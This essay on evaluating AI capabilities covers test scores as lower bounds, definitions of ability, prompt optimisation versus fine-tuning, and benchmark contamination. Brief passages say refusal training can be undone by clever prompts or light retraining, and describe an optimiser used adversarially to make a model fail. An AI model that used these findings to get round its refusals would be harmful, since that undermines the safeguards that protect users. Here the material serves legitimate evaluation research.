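Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe test results as lower bounds, meaning that a model can do at least what it has done and possibly much more. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the memory flaws of one type in a security benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71 percent in one attempt and 100 percent with several.

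Jo and Wilson explain that repeating a test doesn't solve this problem because a model's score shifts in consistent ways with the wording of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding text. Running the same bad prompt a hundred times gives a precise estimate only of how the model does with that prompt. They say nearly all AI benchmarks assume the simplest theory of testing, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. More testing brings the estimate closer to the true score if the errors average out to zero, but consistent shifts remain when the same test is repeated.

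A theory from educational testing gives a way to work out how much a single answer shows about whether a model has a skill. The slip probability, s, is the chance that someone with the necessary skills answers wrongly, and the guess probability, g, is the chance that someone without them answers correctly. A right answer multiplies the odds that the model has the skill by (1 − s)/g, and a wrong answer divides them by (1 − g)/s.

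A zero-shot question might have an open-ended answer that a model without the skill would guess only 2 percent of the time, but an instruction so confusing that even a skilled model gets it wrong 70 percent of the time. If the odds start out even, a right answer makes them 15 to 1 in favour of the skill, while a wrong answer makes them only 1.4 to 1 against. On a clearly worded question with four options, an unskilled model might guess correctly 25 percent of the time and a skilled one might get it wrong 10 percent of the time. A wrong answer is then the stronger evidence, making the odds 7.5 to 1 against, compared with 3.6 to 1 in favour after a right answer. The usual asymmetry, in which a success is stronger evidence than a failure, therefore depends on how easy the questions are to guess and how likely the procedure is to make a capable model fail. A hundred wrong answers may also be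 little more evidence than one if the same misunderstanding caused them all.

### What it means for a model to have an ability

Harding and Sharadin give reasons to be more careful than Barnett and Thiergart, who write that success on a task "conclusively establishes" a capability. They imagine a man called Kevin who correctly sorts Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be picking out the ones in the best condition, which happen to be genuine. Similarly, a language model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition.

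BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words. Its scores fell on examples that researchers had built so that these shortcuts gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 had memorised most of a dataset that researchers use to test reasoning about cause and effect.

According to Harding and Sharadin, most people in the field implicitly hold that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under some set of conditions. This definition allows for failures under other conditions, but under it memorised answers also count as ability. They propose adding a requirement, so that a model has an ability if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. Their shorthand for this is that the model would succeed if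 it "tried", though they don't assume that a model can literally try to do anything.

They also suggest a practical test. If a model is really adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24 and stay the same when the tester replaces "+" with "plus". The tester discards outputs that fail either check and calculates the success rate on the rest.

This can change how the insurance scores look. Suppose that, with an instruction only, the model named a category for just 25 of the 100 letters, got 20 right, and summarised the rest instead. With five examples it might have attempted 56 and got 45 right, and after fine-tuning it might have attempted all 100 and got 80 right. It would then have succeeded on about 80 percent of its attempts in every setting, and the examples and training would only have made it attempt the task more often. But the same scores of 20,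 45 and 80 would also fit a model that attempted every letter in all three settings and got better at sorting them. The tester has to read the answers to find out which happened. Even if the model attempted only 25 letters at first, those may have been the easy ones, and Harding and Sharadin warn against claims that rest on a narrow range of attempts.

One explanation of how different methods work separates how often a model attempts a task from how often it succeeds when it does. On this account, examples in a prompt partly work by getting the model to attempt the right task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it does. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it attempt them less often but leaves the ability in place, which would explain why clever prompts and a little further training can undo the refusals.

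One objection concerns a model that would never write hate speech, whatever the prompt. It seems to have lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers discuss a similar problem in people, such as someone who could dance but becomes too nervous whenever they try. Harding and Sharadin reply that the definition can also require that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. For a language model, an action's availability depends on how likely the model is to produce text that counts as that action.

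A harder objection to answer is that behaviour alone cannot settle what an output is directed at. In translation, for example, almost any change to a sentence changes the correct answer, so the tester has almost no irrelevant changes to try. Harding and Sharadin accept this and say researchers may have to examine the computation inside the model. That makes their definition hard to apply to commercial models whose weights are secret.

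Other definitions of capability don't refer to trying. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines it by the model's probability of solving a problem within a computing budget. Above one threshold, the model can solve the problem reliably, and below a much lower one, it effectively can't. Successes between the two could be luck. This definition is simpler to measure, but it doesn't separate memory from skill, because a memorised answer also has a high probability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as an underlying property that predicts success from the demands of each task. A tester who rates the insurance letters by difficulty could estimate how the model would do on a harder batch. The paper also distinguishes capabilities, where more is always better, from propensities, where too much can be as harmful as too little.

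Harding and Sharadin's account seems most useful for interpreting a surprising score, because it focuses on what the model was doing. The underlying-property account is better for predicting scores on new tasks.

### Three claims about a single model

People draw five main kinds of conclusion from scores, and each one needs different evidence.

| Claim | What has to be true | Setting that supports it |
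|---|---|---|
| The model can do this now | S(M, e) reaches the pass mark for a procedure e that users can follow | Zero-shot, or few-shot if users have examples |
| It could be made to do this | S(M + D, e) reaches the mark for data D and a procedure e within someone's means | Fine-tuned, or prompt-only with more effort |
| It cannot do this | The score stays below the mark for every procedure and dataset within the budget | No single setting, but failure after fine-tuning counts for more than failure zero-shot |
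| It is better than another model | Its score is higher when both models get comparable procedures | The setting in which someone will use them |
| It matches people | Its score is at least as high as that of people with comparable preparation | The setting closest to what the people were given |

Using a score to claim that a model can do something now assumes that the test resembles the work. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that scores 60 percent on a standard set of security questions should do about as well on further questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from the set. To use an example from Harding and Sharadin, a company that wants to classify reviews of romantic comedies needs a test with plenty of those reviews in it. Harding and Sharadin also point out that memorised answers are sometimes good enough. Kevin, for example, could work for an auctioneer who only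 handled vases Kevin had already seen. Few customers are in that position, so a contaminated score is misleading for most of them.

Whether someone could make a model do a task depends on whether they have suitable data, some way to train the model, and the skill to do it properly. The insurance company has 3,000 sorted letters, but a small competitor may have none, and could then learn very little from the score of 80. The amount of training matters too. Harding and Sharadin think that if a model needs very little computing power to learn a task, compared with its original training, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. They suggest using the amount of computing power required as a measure of how hard the ability is to bring out. If ten letters had been enough, it would be more plausible that the released model could already sort complaints.

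To show that a model cannot do something, a tester has to search for a procedure that makes it succeed and fail to find one. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no search is enough, because nobody has a principled way to tell when they have found the best procedure, and later improvements in scaffolds or training could turn a failure into a success. This argument is strong against claims of inability that set no limits on resources such as data and time. It is weaker against a claim such as "no one with a thousand examples and a week of work could get this model to pass", because a series of serious attempts can make that claim more or less probable.

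Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes a failure that did count as evidence of a missing ability. In a 2018 study, researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The researchers had ruled out blurred vision, the networks chose between the same two answers as people, and after so much training they were unlikely to have misunderstood the task. Firestone accepts that another test might still reveal the ability, but argues that few superficial explanations for the failure remained. This conclusion applies to those networks, not to the very different models in use today.

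The model's failure after training on a million examples ruled out more explanations than a zero-shot failure could have. Anyone who relies on a fine-tuned model's failure must still assume that the training was done well, with suitable data and settings. The test budget must also specify the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will nearly always fail a one-attempt test, but it has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000. This counts as an ability for anyone who can make that many attempts and recognise a correct answer. A safety argument based on a model's failure therefore requires testing with a budget at least as large as an attacker's.

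### Comparing two models

Suppose the insurance company tests a second model, which scores 35 zero-shot and 70 after training on the same letters. It scores 15 points higher than the first model when given only an instruction, but 10 points lower after fine-tuning. Which model is better therefore depends on whether the user can train it. A customer who can only give an instruction should prefer the second model, although neither passes without training, while the company should train the first.

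Researchers disagree about how to test two models comparably. The simplest rule is to give both the same prompt. HELM, a large benchmarking project at Stanford, did this deliberately. Its researchers knew that tailored prompts would raise scores and could change the rankings, but they regarded prompts as part of user behavior. Harding and Sharadin object that this confuses what a model can do with what a user can do with it. A prompt that suits one model may hold another back, so they recommend finding the conditions in which each model does best. They would exclude prompts that give away the answer, because a model that repeats it is not attempting the task.

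Choosing between a shared prompt and separate prompts involves much the same trade-off as choosing between standard and customised scaffolds. A shared prompt shows what happens when someone swaps one model for another and changes nothing else. Separate prompts come closer to measuring ability, but only if testers put equal effort into each model, and a developer has an obvious reason to put more effort into its own model. Testers can also make conditions equal by giving every model the same training before the test.

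Comparing two models' average scores also assumes that every question is equally informative. Jo and Wilson point out that under item response theory, which accounts for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak test-takers, two models with the same percentage correct can get different ability estimates if they miss different questions.

### Comparing models with people

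Brown and colleagues thought that one-shot tests, and sometimes zero-shot tests, were the fairest comparison with people. They reasoned that people can do most language tasks after a short instruction or a couple of demonstrations. They also warned that the accidental patterns a fine-tuned model learns could make the comparison unfair. For example, a new employee at the insurance company might sort letters after reading a page of guidance, so comparing that employee with a model trained on 3,000 letters would not be fair.

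People in experiments often practise before they are tested. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat language models on sentences with several nested clauses, where a verb has to agree with a distant noun. Another researcher, Lampinen, noticed that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had taken the test zero-shot. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt to make up for this, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

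This result shows that whether a few-shot test is fair depends on what the people were given. If they had an instruction and no practice, zero-shot is the closest match, but if they had ten practice questions with feedback, ten examples in the prompt would be closer. Their experience before the test is much harder to match. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,700 years to read GPT-3's training text. Testing a person and a model under the same conditions can show how well each does a task, but not which learns more efficiently.

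Firestone's argument relies on a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when tested. Babies stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall and drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands. Other failures are better evidence that competence is missing. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the right vocal tract for speech taught sign language to one called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

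Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and adapting the task to each. An example of the second involves an image classifier that labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". People would normally describe the pattern as bars and swirls, but the classifier could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the classifier more often than they would have by chance.

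Prompting a language model for an answer can hide some of its ability. Researchers can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that the second method often gives better results. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that a model's competence, if it has one, lies in these probabilities, and that its answers to prompts are performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to base models that can't produce the answer format of a psychological test. This matters to researchers who study models' competence, but competence that doesn't show in the answers is of little use to a customer who sees only those answers.

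Researchers disagree about how far to adapt a test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools, but Firestone thinks identical conditions are sometimes unfair. The choice affects how to interpret letter puzzles, for example. Models did well on analogies that used the normal alphabet and worse when researchers scrambled its order, which the researchers took as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version required counting positions, which models at the time could not do reliably without running code, whereas people could look back at the alphabet. Letting the model run code seems fair if the claim is about analogies, because counting is a separate skill, but it would not be fair if the claim were that the model can solve such puzzles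 unaided.

Millière and Rathkopf also reject the view that a model must solve a problem the way people do. They argue that a model can add if it has its own general method for addition, but not if it looks up memorised sums. They consider human thought a good place to start looking, but say that resemblance to people should not be a condition for having an ability. They are responding to the possible objection that human thought is the only sensible yardstick because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language.

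The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, which is a much lower bar than a panel of specialists. Some comparisons use no real people at all. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, a critic might expect a model to get every sentence right while dismissing people's grammatical mistakes as slips. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions this double standard and argues that if people's performance is close to their competence, their errors under matched conditions should count too.

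*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers who compare a model with people to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the model's. By that standard, the insurance company would need more than its fine-tuned model's score of 80 to say that the model matches its staff. It would also have to test staff on the same 100 letters and report how much experience they had of sorting complaints.

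## Prompt-only tests that rely on many labelled examples

A tester can use a lot of data from the task without changing a model's weights. The insurance company with 3,000 sorted letters could fine-tune a model on them. It could also use them to choose the best of fifty instructions, or add the five sorted letters most similar to each new one to the prompt. These last two methods are prompt-only evaluation, but a competitor with only five sorted letters could learn very little from the scores about what results to expect.

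### Tuned and true few-shot learning

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers were using "few-shot" for three settings with very different amounts of data. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the system gets a few examples of the new task but plenty of data from other tasks. In tuned few-shot learning, the system learns from only a few examples, but the tester chooses the prompt or other settings by trying candidates on a large validation set, a set of labelled examples kept for this purpose. In true few-shot learning, the few examples are the only labelled data, so the tester must also use them to choose the prompt.

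Perez and colleagues argue that the tuned setting is not few-shot. A tester who uses 500 labelled letters to choose a prompt containing five others could have trained on all 505, so the fair comparison is with a model fine-tuned on that many. Perez and colleagues count GPT-3's results as tuned, because Brown and colleagues tried different phrasings and numbers of examples to improve accuracy on validation data.

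A "zero-shot" score can depend on labelled data in the same way. CLIP did not train on ImageNet's labelled pictures, but Perez and colleagues noticed in its public code that the developers had used them to tune the captions and class names. The developers reported a 5 percent gain from tuning the prompts alone.

To see what happens without the extra data, Perez and colleagues tested nine language models, the largest being GPT-3, on a fact-retrieval test called LAMA. It covers 41 relations, such as a person's birthplace, and the researchers had up to 16 candidate prompts for each, such as "The birthplace of Dante was". Each model got five solved examples. To choose a prompt from these alone, they hid one example at a time and checked how well the model predicted its answer from the other four. They also tried predicting each example from the ones before it, with similar results.

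Prompts chosen using the five examples scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt on average, closing only 20 to 40 percent of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. There was also about a 27 percent chance that the chosen prompt would be around 13 percent less accurate than the average prompt. Increasing the number of examples to 40 did not consistently improve results for the smaller models, the only ones the researchers had the resources to test this way.

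All nine models are now old, so the size of the gap may not apply to current ones. The reported gap may also have been slightly too large in 2021, because the researchers seem to have chosen the best prompt using the same held-out questions on which they reported its accuracy. When a prompt is chosen that way, its measured accuracy is usually partly due to luck.

### Why the winning prompt's score is too high

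Suppose a tester tries fifty prompts on 100 questions, and every prompt would get 55 percent right in the long run. Each score has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 5 points. The highest of fifty independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The highest-scoring prompt would therefore average about 55 + 2.25 × 5, or 66 percent, even though it is no better than the other 49.

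In practice, the tester would probably give every prompt the same 100 questions, so the scores would not be independent. An unusually easy set of questions raises all fifty scores together, so only the part of the error that differs between prompts helps one of them win. If ρ is the correlation between two prompts' results on the same questions, the winner's expected score is roughly 55 + 2.25 × 5 × √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, any two prompts differ in whether they get the answer right on about 12 of the 100 questions, and the winner should score about 61 percent. If all fifty prompts always gave the same answers, there would be no inflation.

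A fresh test set removes the bias. If the tester picks the winning prompt on the first 100 questions and then scores it on 100 new ones, the prompt's expected score is 55 percent again, because its luck on the first set doesn't carry over. The new score still has a standard error of 5 points, and the bias returns if the tester uses the new questions to choose between prompts.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this inflation in systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instruction and keeps each rewrite that scores better. When the system reused the same 16 questions to judge every rewrite, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported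 gain, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

A small set of questions can also hide a real difference between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts both scored 16 out of 24 on the development questions, but their accuracy differed by 8.3 percentage points on 120 held-out questions.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish between which prompt did best on the questions used in a search and how well the chosen prompt would do on new questions, on average, across repeats of the whole search with the same budget. A company that plans to optimise its own prompts needs the second figure, and the best prompt's score on the search questions is a poor estimate of it. Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers report every prompt they considered, include validation examples in their total of labelled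 examples, and ideally run the final test only once.

### Medprompt

Medprompt, a method that Microsoft researchers developed for GPT-4, is harder to classify. It changes no weights and puts only five examples in each prompt, but it takes them from an entire training set. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tested it on nine medical benchmarks. One was MedQA, which has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The method has three steps:

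1. Before the test, GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and an answer for every training question. The system discards any question that GPT-4 gets wrong.
2. For each test question, the system finds the five most similar training questions that remain and puts them in the prompt, along with GPT-4's reasoning and the answers.
3. GPT-4 answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

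GPT-4 scored 90.2 percent on MedQA with Medprompt, compared with 81.4 percent with a simple five-example prompt. Med-PaLM 2, a model fine-tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5 percent. Increasing the examples to 20 and the votes to 11 raised GPT-4's score only to 90.6 percent.

The written reasoning added 3.4 points, and the examples and the voting added about 2.2 each, although these figures depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts. Only the voting needs no labelled data. The written reasoning needs it because the system uses the correct answers to decide which reasoning to keep.

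Trying many prompt designs could inflate the results, so Nori and colleagues set aside 20 percent of each benchmark and did not look at it until the design was finished. Across the nine benchmarks, GPT-4 averaged 91.3 percent on the set-aside questions and 90.6 percent on the rest, so choosing among designs probably explains little of the improvement.

Even with that check, Medprompt is not a few-shot method, because by Perez and colleagues' way of counting it uses every labelled question in the training set. The score of 90.2 percent shows what someone with a large bank of solved exam questions could get from GPT-4 without training it. Someone who just typed in an exam question should have expected an accuracy closer to 80 percent.

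Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2 both used labelled medical questions, so comparing them is reasonable in that respect. But because they were built on different models, the result can't show whether prompting or fine-tuning makes better use of the same data.

### Optimised prompts compared with fine-tuning

Some researchers have since compared prompting and training on the same model, using software that improves prompts automatically. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used program of this kind. The program runs the model on a few training questions, then has a language model read the transcripts and feedback and write a revised prompt. If the revised prompt does better on those questions, the program scores it on a validation set. At the end, it returns the prompt with the highest validation score.

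The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. They applied both to Qwen3 8B, a small model with downloadable weights, and scored the results on separate test questions.

| Benchmark (scores out of 100) | Original prompt | After GRPO training | With GEPA's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
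| IFBench, following instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer, checking claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA, protecting private information | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks. On the sixth, AIME, GRPO led by about two problems out of 30. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each benchmark, while GEPA used at most 7,051. So if a model fails a prompt-only test and nobody has tried to improve the prompt, the failure is weak evidence about what the model can do.

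The experiment doesn't show that prompting is generally better than fine-tuning, because GRPO learned only from scores, while GEPA could also use written feedback about what had gone wrong. The experiment also didn't compare GEPA with training on correct worked answers. Prompt optimisation and weight training can also be combined. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), a system that kept updating the prompt during weight training scored 22.9 percent on a hard version of HoVer, compared with about 18.6 percent for one that optimised the prompt once and then trained the weights.

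An optimised prompt can be as specific to its task as fine-tuning data. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that their optimised prompts raised scores by 7.1 points on the task they were written for and lowered them by 0.3 points on other tasks. But with a budget of 250 calls to the model, the prompt optimiser GEPA returned the original prompt unchanged in 86 percent of runs.

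Results from other models are mixed. *GFlowPO* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on six tasks chosen because the model had room to improve. The model scored 71.2 percent zero-shot and 71.5 percent few-shot, compared with 76.8 percent using GEPA and 77.5 percent using the paper's own optimiser. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, found no such gain with GPT-4o-mini, which averaged about 74 percent across six benchmarks with their optimiser, no better than with a plain instruction. The model averaged 78.3 percent when given five similar examples retrieved from a pool of 300, much as in Medprompt, but on individual benchmarks the differences between the leading methods were not statistically significant.

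Optimising prompts separately for each model can also change which model looks best. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, ranked five models from 2024 before and after doing this. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.23 across eight datasets, so only about six in ten pairs of models kept their order. This supports Harding and Sharadin's objection to giving every model the same prompt. However, the researchers did not repeat the optimisation, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

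Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, to search for a prompt that would make a model fail without changing the task. The prompt it found added irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, to an ordinary instruction. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76 percent to 10 percent. Most of its responses ended with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number, so the low score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability. Few testers would write such a prompt by accident, but the result shows that a harmless-looking prompt can make a test score very misleading.

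### Whether worked examples still help reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and worked examples can make them less accurate. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the Medprompt study, tested OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. The model scored 96.0 percent on MedQA zero-shot, above GPT-4's 90.2 percent with Medprompt. Adding five examples lowered its score, although voting over several answers still helped.

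One possible explanation is that the examples were too simple for such a model. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this by giving five smaller reasoning models detailed solutions to similar problems, written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy still fell on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, and fell further as the researchers added examples. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percent, and three lowered it by up to 35 percent.

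The researchers identified two causes. When an example resembled the question, the models sometimes copied its steps even though the problem was different. They also failed to apply useful strategies from the examples. Results improved when the model wrote down what it could learn from an example, then solved the new problem without seeing the example's solution. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME from 34 to 48 percent, so the examples contained useful information.

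*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) concludes that few-shot tests using a dataset's own worked solutions can substantially underestimate modern models, and recommends zero-shot prompts as a more reliable baseline for reasoning.

That advice does not suit every task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested three recent commercial models on a puzzle about patterns of fruit names, without letting them write out their reasoning. The only instruction was to complete the pattern, and examples helped considerably. GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80 percent right with 32 examples. Examples are probably most useful when, as here, the instruction doesn't fully explain the task, and least useful when the model already has a good method.

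## Zero-shot tests of models already trained for the task

A zero-shot score doesn't show what the model had learned before the test. Suppose the developer of the insurance company's model had included 50,000 sorted complaint letters from other firms in its post-training. The model might then sort 80 of the 100 test letters correctly with only an instruction, and most researchers would still call the test zero-shot. A rival model that had not been trained on the task might sort only 20 correctly.

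The company can use both scores to choose between the models. But the scores don't show that the first model is better at learning an unfamiliar task from an instruction, because that model was already trained to sort complaints.

### What a model may have seen before the test

Earlier training can overlap with a benchmark to different degrees. The table uses GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems, as an example.

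| Earlier training | What the training data included | What a high score may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | GSM8K's own test questions, often with answers | Memory of the answers |
| Soft contamination | The same problems in different words | Memory of the method for those problems |
| Training on the test task | Other school mathematics problems with solutions | Mathematical skill, plus practice with this kind of question |
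| Instruction tuning on other tasks | Translations, summaries and reviews written as instructions, but no mathematics | Skill at following instructions, applied to a new kind of task |

Nearly all researchers agree that test questions should stay out of the training data, but they disagree much more about training on similar questions. Developers often include these to make the model better at the task.

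### What FLAN held out

Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a model on many tasks, each written as an instruction. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, did this to a Google model with 137 billion weights and called the result FLAN. They call the fine-tuned model a zero-shot learner because its training left out the types of task it was tested on.

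The FLAN researchers collected 62 datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. To test FLAN on judging whether one sentence follows from another, they trained a copy without any datasets of that type. They also left out the paraphrase datasets, because recognising a paraphrase is a similar skill. Each cluster they tested needed a separately trained model. Google Research's *Introducing FLAN* explains that leaving out single datasets would not have been enough, since practice on one set of questions and answers might help with another.

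FLAN did better zero-shot than GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. For that count, the researchers used whichever instruction had scored best on labelled development questions, so Perez and colleagues would probably call the results tuned. FLAN beat its own base model on only three of seven tasks that mostly amount to finishing a sentence. Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at the held-out tasks.

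FLAN's scores are good evidence that training on some types of task can help with others. A zero-shot score for a current chatbot rarely supports the same conclusion, because a developer trying to build the best product has little reason to leave a whole type of task out of training, and outsiders usually can't check whether one was left out.

### Leaked and reworded test questions

Contamination can be easy to see when a model reproduces test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four base models and 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few worked examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out further test questions in their original order. It also reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from the programming benchmark HumanEval.

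The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any options and the reference answer. ERNIE fully reproduced 96.3 percent of the questions in HumanEval, 85.4 percent in the science benchmark OpenBookQA and 80.1 percent in GSM8K. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9.1, 0 and 0.8 percent.

When the researchers marked every leaked answer wrong, a severe adjustment, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last of the four models. On GSM8K, its score fell from 91.2 to 17.2 percent. Only 19.9 percent of the questions had not leaked, so ERNIE must have answered about 86 percent of those correctly. Either it could solve most such problems, or it had seen those questions too but did not recite them. The experiment is strong evidence that test questions entered ERNIE's training data, but much weaker evidence that ERNIE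 is the least able of the four.

A score that looks clean doesn't rule out contamination either. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added five copies of a test set to the data of small models during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The models' advantage over clean models faded as pretraining continued, then returned after post-training, when it exceeded 2 percent in all but one case. A tester who checked the models only before post-training could have missed the contamination.

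Reworded questions are harder to find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that set the same task as a test question, set a broader task that includes it, or supply the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic programming tasks, and for 76 percent of the programming-contest problems in their CodeForces test set. The best single filter that developers use to remove test questions caught only 6.5 percent of these items.

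Some of this overlap is probably unavoidable. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain several of those. The researchers therefore also measured the effect of such items by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When reworded items appeared at roughly the rate the researchers had found in real training data, 4 in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

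The model had not memorised the unseen half, so it had learned something more general. But its score on a related benchmark of detective stories did not change. The researchers think this suggests the model had learned to do MuSR rather than to reason better. However, Olmo 3 scores near chance on those stories, so they are a poor test of improvement.

### Task contamination in GPT-3's generation

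In an earlier study, *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) looked for this kind of practice by comparing dates. They defined zero-shot more strictly than most researchers do, as a test of a model that has never seen an example of the task. They used "task contamination" to mean that the data a model learned from included training examples for the task. By their definition, the insurance company's test in the opening example would not be zero-shot.

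"Task Contamination: Language Models May Not Be Few-Shot Anymore" tested 12 models, including the original GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA, on 16 classification datasets. It checked whether each model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. Models did so more often on datasets released before their training data was collected than on newer ones. The newer datasets did not seem to be harder, because the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuned models showed no relation to a dataset's release year.

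Li and Flanigan also asked the models to produce training examples for each task. In 51 combinations of model and dataset, the dataset was newer than the model's training data and the model produced no examples. The model did significantly better than the baseline in only one of the 51.

That result is dated because several of the models were weak by today's standards. The models without instruction tuning could not follow a request to produce examples, so their failure to do so proves little. Current models can do well on tasks designed to be unfamiliar, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. Comparing dates also can't show how much of a score comes from practice, and Li and Flanigan's more direct evidence is mixed. Alpaca, a LLaMA variant, improved by 14.6 percent on a film-review task after seeing eight examples of it, but by 24.2 percent on another task after seeing none.

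### Newer and older models at equal compute

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measures the effect of training on a test's task by training every model further on that task. The paper uses "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test when training a model. For example, a developer might add instructions and answers to the pretraining data, rewrite documents as questions and answers, or choose a data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores.

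One study tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions that test knowledge. Each prompt contained five worked examples, so these were few-shot tests, but earlier training on the task can affect a zero-shot score in the same way.

The researchers split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because developers began to mention such practices in their technical reports late that year. Moving the date by two months in either direction made little difference. To compare models fairly, they estimated training compute as 6 times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, used 8.4 × 10²³ operations, and Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion, used 7.2 × 10²³. The two therefore count as nearly equal in compute despite their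 difference in size.

They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

- A is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- C is its training compute.
- c is the point, on the logarithmic scale, at which scores start to rise above guessing.
- α is how much accuracy rises for each further unit of log C.
- N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
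- θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on a four-option test.

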